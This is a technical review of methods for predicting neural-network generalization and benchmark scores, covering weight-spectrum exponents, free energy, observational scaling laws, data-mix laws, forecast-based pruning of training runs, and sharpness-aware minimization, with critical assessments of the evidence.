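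The expectation that good networks have small exponents comes from an analogy with statistical physics, where heavy tails appear in systems with correlations at many scales. By this analogy, a layer that has learned correlations in the data at many scales should have a small $\alpha$. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the common interpretation, in which an $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 indicates a well-regularized model, a value below 2 indicates overfitting, and a value above 4 indicates a layer that is under-trained and nearly random.

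To get one number for a network with $L$ layers, Martin and colleagues weight each exponent by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l \log \lambda_{\max,l}$$

Suppose a network has two layers with exponents of 2 and 4 and largest eigenvalues of 100 and 10. With base-10 logarithms, the weighted alpha is (2 × 2 + 4 × 1)/2 = 4. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 leaves its exponent unchanged but makes its largest eigenvalue 100 times as large, so weighted alpha, unlike the plain average of the exponents, depends on the scale of the weights.

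### How well the exponents track accuracy

Martin and colleagues took reported ImageNet accuracies for series of released classifiers and fitted a straight line relating accuracy to each measure. The table compares weighted alpha with the logarithm of the spectral norm, which uses only the largest eigenvalues. Kendall's τ is negative because networks with smaller values are more accurate.

| Series | Models | R², spectral norm | R², weighted alpha | τ, spectral norm | τ, weighted alpha |
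|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet, larger set | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because each line was scored on the same models it was fitted to, and a line fitted to four unrelated points has an average R² of about 0.33. The models in the small series also differ mainly in depth, and the number of layers, which is part of each ResNet's name, ranks the five ResNets just as perfectly. The 19 ResNets are better evidence, and weighted alpha clearly beats the spectral norm on them.

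Comparisons between series are harder. In the VGG networks, the exponent rises from about 2 in the first layers to about 5 in the later convolutional ones. In the deepest ResNet it stays near 2 in almost every layer, and in the DenseNets it reaches 8. All of these networks classify well, so an exponent above 4 doesn't necessarily mean that a layer is bad. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures. They also ran regressions within many more architectures, but their summary includes only those where the measure rose with test error, as the theory predicts, so readers can't tell from it how often the measure fails.

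Weighted alpha can rank the worse of two networks higher even when they share an architecture. OpenAI's first GPT has the same layout as the later GPT2-small but was trained on poorer data. GPT's weighted alpha is 7.01, which wrongly makes it look better than GPT2-small, at 9.62. Martin and colleagues trace this to "scale collapse", in which some layers of the poorly trained network have unusually small weights that pull the weighted average down. The exponents are higher in GPT, as expected, reaching 12, while those in GPT2-small stay below about 6. But among the larger GPT2 models, the plain average of the exponents hardly changes (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81, from smallest to largest), while weighted alpha falls steadily. A user therefore has to know whether a network is well trained before choosing between the two measures.

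### A theory of why spectra predict quality

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical explanation in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. They divide a network into its final layer, with weight matrix $W$, and the layers before it, which turn an image into a list of features. They then ask how easily a final layer could fit the training targets using those features.

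The marginal likelihood is the average probability of the training targets when the final layer's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. It is high if many plausible final layers would fit the data. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower free energy is better.

Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues remove this requirement by assuming that the network performs regression with squared error, fits its training targets exactly, and does so with the smallest final-layer weights that can. $W$ then carries the needed information about how the features relate to the targets. Apart from terms that are equal for all models trained on the same dataset, the free energy becomes

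$$\mathcal F = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\omega_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\omega_i \;+\; \frac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs and $\omega_i$ are the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$. In this formula, $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how small the random weights are expected to be. The first term penalizes large eigenvalues and the second penalizes small ones.

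At the $\lambda$ that minimizes $\mathcal F$, the free energy depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For eigenvalues of 1 and 4, these means are 2.5 and 2, and the free energy is ½ ln(2.5/2) = 0.11 plus a constant. For 1 and 100, it is 0.81 plus the same constant. The free energy is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal, so that the spectrum has no tail.

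To bring in heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues assume that large trained matrices follow a particular family of spectra whose density far out in the tail is proportional to

$$x^{\frac{\kappa}{2\gamma}-1+\frac{\kappa}{2}}\,e^{-\beta x}$$

where $\gamma$ is the matrix's ratio of columns to rows. Raising $\kappa$ or lowering $\beta$, with the other fixed, makes the tail heavier. They prove that, when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the free energy has a single minimum at $\kappa/\beta = 2\gamma/\lambda$. If the ratio stays at this best value, the free energy keeps falling as $\kappa$ rises.

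These results match the older theory less closely than Wilson and colleagues suggest. By their formulas, $\kappa/\beta$ is proportional to the average eigenvalue, so the first result amounts to a best overall size for the weights. In the second, $\beta$ has to rise along with $\kappa$, which cuts off the far tail sooner. The theory predicts a best shape for the spectrum, and it doesn't imply that heavier tails are better in general.

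### Tests on old and new weights

Wilson and colleagues compared both measures on image classifiers from torchvision, a standard software library. They used the old weights that Martin and colleagues had studied and the weights available in May 2026, which developers had tuned further for performance. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each measure and ImageNet accuracy. Like Kendall's τ, ρ compares two rankings, and its ideal value here is −1.

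| Released classifiers | Weighted alpha | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, old weights | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| VGG, old weights | −0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNets, DenseNets and VGG pooled, old weights | −0.87 | 0.48 |
| ResNets, current weights | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| ConvNeXts, current weights | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| All without dropout or transformers, current weights | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| All with dropout before the final layer, current weights | −0.45 | 0.00 |
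| All vision transformers, current weights | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Weighted alpha ranked the old ResNets perfectly but did little better than chance on the current ones, in what was close to a test on a held-out model family. Neither the architecture nor the dataset was new, so the failure probably comes from the newer training recipes. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the current weights are over-regularized in some sense.

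The free energy does much better on the current convolutional networks, but its figure of −0.71 excludes networks with dropout and vision transformers, on which it doesn't work. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the final layer, and that a vision transformer may not divide neatly into features and a final layer. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the failures.

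The evidence from language models is weaker. Free energy correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. A random ordering of six models would give correlations at least this negative about 9% and 5% of the time, respectively. Parameter count would probably rank the models better, since larger models in a series usually score higher. The assumptions behind the free energy formula also fit language models poorly, because many of these models never fit their training data exactly. The Pythia test needed a second version of the formula that, strictly, can't compare models whose final layers differ in width.

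Wilson and colleagues also followed individual networks through training. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the free energy correlated with test loss at 0.93 or higher, but they had set $\lambda$ using the epoch with the lowest test loss, which requires a test set. When they computed $\lambda$ from the weights at each epoch, the correlation was very poor. They acknowledge this and leave finding a way to set $\lambda$ in advance to future work. For Pythia, both ways of setting $\lambda$ worked.

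In another run, they trained a ResNet-18 on randomly permuted CIFAR-10 labels. The free energy still tracked the test loss once the network had memorized the labels, with a correlation of 0.82. But this correlation is across stages of one run. It doesn't show whether the free energy can be used to distinguish a network that memorized random labels from one that learned true ones, which is a harder problem.

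### Predicting benchmark scores from other benchmark scores

Developers of language models already forecast performance with scaling laws, such as

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), and $L$ the loss on new text. If that text comes from the same source as the training text, $L$ is the counterpart of test error. Most regressions across released models predict something else: a score on a benchmark, such as the share of exam questions or programming tasks that a model gets right. Benchmark questions don't come from the source of the training text. A low score may mean that the model generalizes badly, or only that its training data contained little on the subject. There is also no generalization gap to predict, because a model isn't supposed to have trained on the benchmark.

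Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on eight common benchmarks for 77 models. The models belong to 21 families, each trained by one developer with a similar recipe, usually at several sizes. The scores rise and fall together so strongly that three weighted combinations of them account for about 97% of the variation. The first accounts for nearly 80% by itself and resembles an overall average. Ruan and colleagues treat the three combinations as a model's capabilities $S$ and use two relations:

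$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad y \approx \sigma(w^{\top}S + b)$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $y$ is the score on a new task, and $\sigma$ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The coefficients $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between model families, since some get more capability from the same compute. The second relation is the same for every family, so one regression can use models from all families.

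Ruan and colleagues fitted their predictor on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and tested it on the 30 larger ones. The tasks included four on which small models stay near chance and larger ones suddenly improve. Predictions based on the models' capabilities had much lower error than predictions based on training compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by fitting only on models below a quarter of the usual compute limit, because too many of the others already had nearly perfect scores. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

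This split tests extrapolation to stronger models more than to unfamiliar families. For example, Llama-2 7B was in the fitting group, and the two larger Llama-2 models were in the test group. The method also requires running a new model on the other benchmarks first, so it can't predict a score from a planned training recipe.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) extends the same idea to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, for which developers and others had published 23% of the possible scores. Its predictor estimates the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points on held-out scores. For 27 newly released models, the predictor used only data from before each release and five known scores for the new model, and its median error was 4.83 points. Predictions were more accurate when the collection already included similar models.

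### Predicting scores from size, data and design

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, predicted the benchmark scores of 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They used features including parameter count, number of training tokens, architectural details, and the shares of web text, code, books and other sources in the training data. Many developers don't disclose these shares, so the researchers also generated thousands of texts from each model with an empty prompt and classified the results. For models with known training data, the share of web-like text in the generated texts had a correlation of 0.92 with the real share.

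They fitted boosted decision trees on two thirds of the models and predicted scores for the remaining third, doing this for each third in turn. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Always guessing the median | Parameters and tokens | With design and data features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5 examples given (exam questions) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 13.23 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
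| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| LAMBADA (missing last words) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

Scale accounts for most of the predictive accuracy on exam and science questions. Adding the other features reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. Liu and colleagues added them one at a time, keeping whichever reduced the error most. They seem to have used the same models to choose the features and to evaluate them, which would somewhat overstate the improvement.

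The share of code in the training data was among the most influential features. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code did better at programming but worse at several language tasks, and a share of 15–25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Architectural choices unrelated to size had only minor effects.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, put the data mix directly into a scaling law. They sorted training data into eight domains and multiplied the data term of the law above by

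$$\prod_k (u_k D)^{-g_k u_k}$$

where $u_k$ is domain $k$'s share of the tokens. A positive $g_k$ means that data from this domain reduces the loss on a benchmark faster than average. They fitted the law separately to each of 11 benchmarks, using 52 models with up to 20 billion parameters. The median cross-validated R² was 0.906. On HumanEval, R² rose from 0.41 with parameters and tokens alone to 0.92 with the data mix. Adding interactions between pairs of domains barely changed the median, to 0.912.

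Thirty of the 52 models come from one project, DataDecide, which removed code, mathematics or other sources from its training data. This makes the collection more informative than a random set of releases. It also makes cross-validation an easier test, because models from the same project appear in both the training and test sets.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used a stricter split that removed the test models' entire families from the fitting group. Its law, which explains scores through a few underlying skills, had about the same error as Sloth, an earlier law of this kind. A simpler baseline, with compute and a separate constant for each family, was slightly more accurate than the new law. Modelling skills therefore did not improve accuracy on unfamiliar families, though the paper argues that it makes the law easier to interpret.

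| Study | Predicts from | Models left out of the fitting | Error or fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | other benchmark scores | 30 larger models | lower error than compute |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | five known scores | 27 newly released models | median error 4.83 points |
| Liu and colleagues | size, data, design | a third at a time | 2.3–6.9 points on accuracy benchmarks |
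| Hamidieh and colleagues | size, data mix | a fifth at a time | median R² 0.906 |
| *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* | size, data, underlying skills | whole families | slightly worse than a simple baseline |

### What observation cannot settle

Developers want to know how changing one part of a training recipe would affect a model's score. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal experiment for this, which trains the same model twice, with and without the change. Released models differ in many ways at once because developers choose settings together. If newer models combine a new type of layer with better filtered data, a regression may attribute the effect of the data to the layer. The estimated effect can even have the wrong sign, as in the Simpson's paradox in the contest data.

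König and colleagues use release date as their main example. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could training data, which developers have increasingly adapted to benchmark tasks. A regression could separate the two explanations only if the models were alike in everything else that affects the score, and König and colleagues point out that observational data can't show whether they are.

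Statistical adjustment helps with recorded differences between models. *AI Cartography* (2026) adjusted leaderboard scores for who contributed a model and how it was deployed, and larger models still had clearly higher general ability. But developers often keep the data mix secret, and for proprietary models even the number of parameters. The data in Hamidieh and colleagues' study also can't separate the effects of model size and token count, because, as they note, large models usually train on more tokens. Data mix is nearly unrelated to size in their collection, which makes the coefficients for data mix more trustworthy.

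Models also share training data and ancestry, so 90 models provide less information than 90 independent experiments would. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark, found direct evidence that models in the same family share weaknesses. Its builders selected sentences that had fooled a panel of models from five developers. When they kept only sentences chosen without Meta's panel model, the scores of Meta's models rose by 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. DeepSeek's and xAI's rose by 0.07 in the same test. For Meta and DeepSeek, the gain remained when the panel model itself was left out. A predictor fitted on one model therefore has an advantage on others in its family, much as with repeated seeds in DEMOGEN. According to König and colleagues, if a change helps one family and harms another, a regression that pools the families gives an average that may be right for neither.

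If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, a high score partly reflects memorization. A predictor could still be accurate, because training data that contain one benchmark may well contain others, and the scores would rise together. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for this. Their advance predictions guard against adjusting a formula until it fits known results, but newer models may also have trained on the same benchmarks.

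Training on similar tasks has a comparable effect even without leaked questions. König and colleagues describe a study in which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave released models extra training on task-relevant data, to show that such training explains much of the apparent gain in efficiency. König and colleagues consider this approach powerful but warn that it measures how well a model adapts rather than what it originally learned.

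Poor models are less likely to be released, so Liu and colleagues checked whether their noisier estimates were also larger, a common sign of selective reporting. After they corrected for this, the advantages of three popular architectural choices were small, between 0.015 and 0.034 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. They concede that no correction can account for designs that nobody trained or reported.

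Training new models is the most convincing way to answer all these objections. Liu and colleagues call their findings observational and say that causal claims need experiments, so they trained models with 460 million parameters on different data mixes. About 8% code worked best for language tasks alone and 15–25% for language and programming together, as the regression had suggested. More web text generally hurt performance on TruthfulQA, though by one measure a model with 50% web text did slightly better than one with 30%.

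Hamidieh and colleagues also describe their coefficients as associations. They used the coefficients to design the best and worst data mixes for three benchmarks, then trained small models on these mixes and on an equal mix of all domains. The table gives the change in loss on each benchmark's correct answers relative to the equal mix, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Parameters | Benchmark | Predicted best mix | Predicted worst mix |
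|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | HumanEval | −12.4% | +18.6% |
| 30 million | GSM8K | −2.1% | +6.5% |
| 30 million | IFEval (following instructions) | +4.3% | +6.9% |
| 150 million | HumanEval | −16.9% | +21.9% |
| 150 million | GSM8K | −14.7% | −3.2% |
| 150 million | IFEval (following instructions) | −3.0% | 0.0% |

The predicted best mix beat the predicted worst mix in all six comparisons. But an equal mix would have been better than the predicted best mix for IFEval at the smaller size, and the predicted worst mix for GSM8K beat the equal mix at the larger size. Each mix also changes several domains at once, so the experiment supports the formula's overall direction more than any single coefficient. Whether the same advice holds for much larger models is uncertain, since König and colleagues cite cases where conclusions about training data reversed when other settings changed.

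## Using predictors to choose or train better networks

Hamidieh and colleagues used a regression to derive data mixes, a rare case of a predictor leading to better models. Most predictors work best on networks like those they were fitted on, which suggests that they offer little help with designing new ones. Their forecasts can still help someone decide which of many half-trained networks to finish. Changing the training itself so that networks get better predicted scores is riskier, because training will improve the score by any available means, including ones that don't reduce test error.

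### Stopping weak runs early

Developers often train many candidates with different settings and keep the best. To save computation, they can measure each candidate's accuracy on held-out images during training and stop the worst ones. But they can stop the wrong candidates when learning curves cross. Among 192 ResNet-18s of varied width, trained on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs, the accuracy ranking at epoch 10 had a Kendall's τ of 0.814 with the final ranking, but at epoch 50, τ was only 0.551.

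Städeli and colleagues tested whether forecasts of final accuracy help choose better networks. They used six collections of small convolutional networks (CNNs), two of ResNet-18s and one of vision transformers. In each collection, they fitted predictors on some of the completed runs and replayed others as if they were still in progress. Every five epochs, they ranked the remaining runs by predicted final accuracy, kept a fixed share and permanently stopped the rest. With 40 runs and a share of 50%, this leaves 20, then 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The accuracy lost to pruning is the final accuracy of the best original run minus that of the best run kept. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, over several starting epochs and shares from 10% to 90%.

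| Runs ranked by | CNNs | ResNet-18s and vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 0.51 | 6.43 |
| Forecast by a neural network from past accuracy | 0.56 | 2.47 |
| Forecast by boosted trees from past accuracy and loss | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Forecast by boosted trees from weight statistics | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Forecast by boosted trees from both | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Current accuracy here is accuracy on the test set, so it serves as an ordinary validation score. It is hard to beat on the CNNs, because the best runs finish so close together that a wrong choice makes little difference. On the other three collections, choosing by current accuracy gives up 6.4 points on average, and 12.7 on the vision transformers. Learning from earlier runs how accuracy and loss usually develop closes most of this gap. Adding weight statistics reduces it by another 0.34 points, with a 95% interval of 0.18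 to 0.51. The weights help more when the goal is to keep several good networks. With them, 72% of the networks that should have been kept were kept, compared with 20% for forecasts from accuracy and loss and 11% for current accuracy.

On Tiny ImageNet, keeping between 10% and 75% of the runs at each round saved 45–79% of the training epochs. On the vision transformers, starting early and keeping 10–50% of the runs at each round saved 89–92%. But ranking runs by current accuracy on the same schedule saves almost as many epochs, so the benefit of forecasting is that a better run survives. The savings also don't count the epochs used to train the completed runs that the predictor learned from.

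Some forecasts did not help. Accuracy five epochs ahead is easier to predict than final accuracy, but ranking networks by that forecast reduced the accuracy lost only from 6.3 to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. Ranking the vision transformers by the predictions of a transformer that read a compressed version of all the weights lost 28 points, more than twice as much as ranking them by current accuracy.

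Weight statistics may also succeed only because they reveal settings that anyone starting a run already knows. Predictors using these statistics identified 99% of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s that should have survived, but these networks differ mainly in width, which the statistics could reveal. Städeli and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a baseline that receives the settings directly. They also fitted each predictor on runs from the collection it later pruned, so their method suits someone who repeats similar sweeps. It is untested on a new architecture.

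Once networks have finished training, there is no future accuracy to forecast, and a validation set is a strong alternative to a predictor. In experiments by Nakai and colleagues, the best sharpness measure had no clear advantage over a validation set.

### How optimizing a measure can break it

A measure can track test error well across ordinary networks and stop doing so once training targets it. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, analyses a simple case. The final layer of a classifier multiplies a list of features $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, which has one row per class. The results are the logits, which the network turns into class probabilities $p$. Researchers have used the following quantity as a stand-in for the sharpness of this layer:

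$$B = \lVert W\rVert^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,\big(1-\lVert p\rVert^2\big)$$

With two classes and a single feature, $h=1$, weights of 1 and −1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and $B$ is 2 × 1 × 0.21 = 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights makes them 11 and 9. Both logits rise by 10, and the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the logits. But $\lVert W\rVert^2$ rises from 2 to 202, so $B$ rises to 42.4.

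Suppose that ordinary networks with a low $B$ tend to have a low test error. Someone might then add a penalty on $B$ to the training loss. Starting from weights of 11 and 9, training could subtract 10 from both, which would reduce $B$ by 99% without changing any prediction or the test error.

Comparing ordinary networks would hardly reveal this problem. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets trained without any such penalty, the part of the weights shared by all classes added only 10–12% to $B$, and weight decay then shrank it further. The shared part becomes important when training rewards a high $B$, because every step then multiplies it by a factor greater than 1, as Opazo shows. In five CIFAR-10 runs where nothing limited its growth, it passed the threshold for runaway growth by the fourth epoch.

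Researchers had used this kind of reward to test whether networks need flatness to generalize. In Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs, it lowered test accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Accuracy recovered after the reward ended and the optimizer settings changed as scheduled. These results don't prove that sharpness hurts generalization, because the reward can push two networks in different directions even when their predictions are identical. In 45 pairs of such networks, whose values of $B$ differed by a factor of 100, a single training step made the predictions differ. Opazo therefore leaves open whether flatness is necessary. Subtracting the average row from $W$ before computing $B$ fixes this particular flaw in the reward.

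### Rewarding agents for predicted generalization

Moulin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, used a trained predictor as a training target. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a network called an agent chooses actions in a game and learns from rewards. They used a maze game called Minigrid and a platform game called Coinrun, both of which generate levels from a random seed. Minigrid has far fewer possible levels, so in that game they added random noise to the agent's observations to make sure the tests were new to it. An agent's generalization score is its average reward on levels it has not seen, so the score corresponds to test accuracy rather than to the generalization gap.

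They trained a collection of agents for each game, including 3,000 for Coinrun. Following Unterthiner and colleagues, they summarized each layer's weights with seven statistics. They kept the statistics that correlated best with the score and fitted a small neural network to predict the score from them. On agents left out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.885 with the true scores in the maze but only 0.568 in Coinrun, where a straight line through the predictions explains about a third of the variance in scores (0.568² = 0.32).

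They then added the predicted score $G$ to the loss of PPO, a standard training algorithm:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - c\,G(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the agent's weights and $c$ sets the strength of the new term. They froze the predictor during this training, because otherwise the optimizer could have raised $G$ by changing the predictor instead of the agent. They trained 30 agents with each version of the loss and tested them every 50,000 steps on 1,000 new levels. In both games, the agents with the added term had a higher average reward throughout training. Moulin and colleagues show this only as curves, without stating the size of the gain. They also chose $c$ = 0.5 because it improved generalization most among the values they tried, and they describe no similar tuning of standard PPO.

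Even with the predictor frozen, training can move the agent's weights to values for which the predictor is wrong, much as $B$ can fall without any change in predictions. They did not compare predicted and actual scores after the new training, which they would have needed to do to rule this out.

The gain may also have little to do with what the predictor learned. Minimums, maximums and quartiles each depend on only one or two weights in a layer, so changing them affects few weights directly. Of the statistics kept, only the variance depends on every weight. If the predictor favoured a low variance, the new term would have acted much like weight decay, which often improves generalization. The study doesn't include a comparison with ordinary weight decay, which would have tested this.

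### Enlarging margins

Jiang and colleagues hoped that their margin predictor would lead to new training objectives. The simplest candidate, the lead of the true class's logit over the others, has a flaw like that of $B$. Multiplying the final layer by 10 makes every lead ten times as large without changing any prediction. Dividing the lead by its gradient avoids this, because the gradient grows by the same factor.

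The data also limit how large a margin can get. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained small networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. They increased the inner radius in steps from 0 to 0.9 times the outer radius. The largest margin any training method could achieve is half the gap between the circles, so it fell from 0.5 to 0.05 times the outer radius. All 100 networks at every setting still classified the test points perfectly, so a small margin did not indicate poor generalization here.

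Wei and Ma proposed the all-layer margin, which measures how much the activations throughout a network must be perturbed to change its answer. A closely related method perturbs the weights instead, and researchers have tested it much more widely.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness, the rise in training loss under small changes to the weights, was the best measure in the experiments by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, and Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, cite that result as a reason to penalize it. Their method, SAM, is the clearest case of a generalization measure leading to better training, although sharpness is a fixed formula and not a trained predictor. For weights $w$ and training loss $L$, sharpness is

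$$S(w) = \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)$$

where $\rho$ limits the size of the change $\epsilon$. SAM minimizes $L(w)+S(w)$, which is the highest loss within distance $\rho$, plus a penalty on large weights. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each training step uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch of examples.
2. Move uphill by $\epsilon = \rho\, g/\lVert g\rVert$. If $g$ is (3, 4) and $\rho$ is 0.05, the move is (0.03, 0.04).
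3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

Each step needs two gradients instead of one, so a fair comparison gives ordinary training twice as many epochs. The table shows the test errors, in percent, for this comparison on ImageNet, along with the lowest error from ordinary training at 100, 200 or 400 epochs.

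| Network | SAM, 200 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs | Ordinary, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 20.3 |

With half these budgets, SAM's advantage on ResNet-50 disappeared (22.5% against 22.3%). SAM reduced the error of a wide ResNet from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. The gain was smaller for a network that already used strong safeguards against overfitting (from 10.6% to 10.3% on CIFAR-100). The gain was largest when training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomly flipped 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy on correctly labeled test images was 26.2% with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM.

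SAM also seemed to work by finding flatter minima, as intended. In a wide ResNet, it reduced the largest curvature of the loss in any direction from about 24 to 1.0. If the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, sharpness at $\rho$ = 0.05 falls from ½ × 24 × 0.05² = 0.03 to about 0.001.

### Sharpness as a predictor in newer networks

If flatness is why SAM works, flatter networks should generally have lower test error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They used adaptive sharpness, which scales the change to each weight by that weight's size, so rescaling layers doesn't affect it. In the table, a negative relation means sharper networks had lower test error.

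| Networks | What varied | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | augmentation, weight decay, dropout | near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, epochs, augmentation and others | weak on ImageNet, negative on altered kinds of images |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on one task | random seed only | τ of at most 0.04 |
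| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, SAM, augmentation, image blending | τ of 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of sharpness |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | same as for the ResNet-18s | no strong positive relation, −0.68 in one version |

The BERT models had plenty of variation to predict, with errors ranging from 45% to 95% on one set of unusual test sentences. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNet-18s with the same augmentation and blending, but not when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled networks with different settings.

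In the CIFAR-10 networks, sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter networks. High learning rates often help a ResNet that starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning they can erase useful features learned in pretraining, which hurts accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. The same fall in sharpness can therefore accompany better or worse generalization.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that the right kind of sharpness to use depends on the data. They use a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the model's average sharpness over random changes to the weights equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those values. Suppose two solutions, with coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), fit the training data equally well. The first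 looks flatter by average sharpness (3 versus 4), but the second looks flatter by worst-case sharpness (1 versus 3). Average sharpness is the better guide if only a few inputs actually matter, and worst-case sharpness is better if they all do.

None of this contradicts SAM's results, because adding SAM changes one part of a training recipe, while networks in a pool differ in many settings at once. A developer can try SAM and check on a validation set whether it helps, even if sharpness doesn't rank finished networks well.

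### Why SAM works

SAM may not even make networks flatter by every measure. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with and without SAM, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of examples. Larger values of both sharpness measures in the table mean a sharper network, although the second measure's name suggests the opposite.

| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy (%) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
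|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 72.0 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 79.4 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 53.0 | 0.294 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM | 55.6 | 0.399 | 123.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ordinary | 50.3 | 0.479 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | SAM | 53.7 | 0.427 | – |

SAM raised both accuracy and sharpness on the two CIFAR datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy but slightly lowered sharpness. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest SAM makes a network robust in the directions that matter, even if the network is still sharp by broader measures. They think greater sharpness can reflect a more complex function that the task requires.

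Differences in confidence could also explain the CIFAR results. These measures approach zero as a network becomes certain about its training images. In the formula for $B$ with two classes, the last factor is 0.0198 if the network is 99% confident and 0.0002 if it is 99.99% confident. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with SAM were less overconfident on test images, so they may also have been less certain about the training images, which alone could raise their measured sharpness.

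Theory also suggests that flatness doesn't fully explain generalization. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer networks on a simple task. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two. A network can memorize the training set by giving each example its own hidden unit, which outputs zero for every other input, but it then gets every unseen input wrong. Wen and colleagues prove that, if the hidden units have biases, some of these memorizing networks are as flat as any network that fits the data.

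Whether SAM finds a network that generalizes depends on small details of the architecture. Without biases, all the flattest networks generalize, given enough examples, and SAM finds one of them. With biases, the network SAM finds fails to generalize. With biases and a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden activations, some of the flattest networks still generalize badly, but SAM finds one that generalizes well. Since these networks are equally flat, something else about the training must favour the ones that generalize, but Wen and colleagues do not know what it is.

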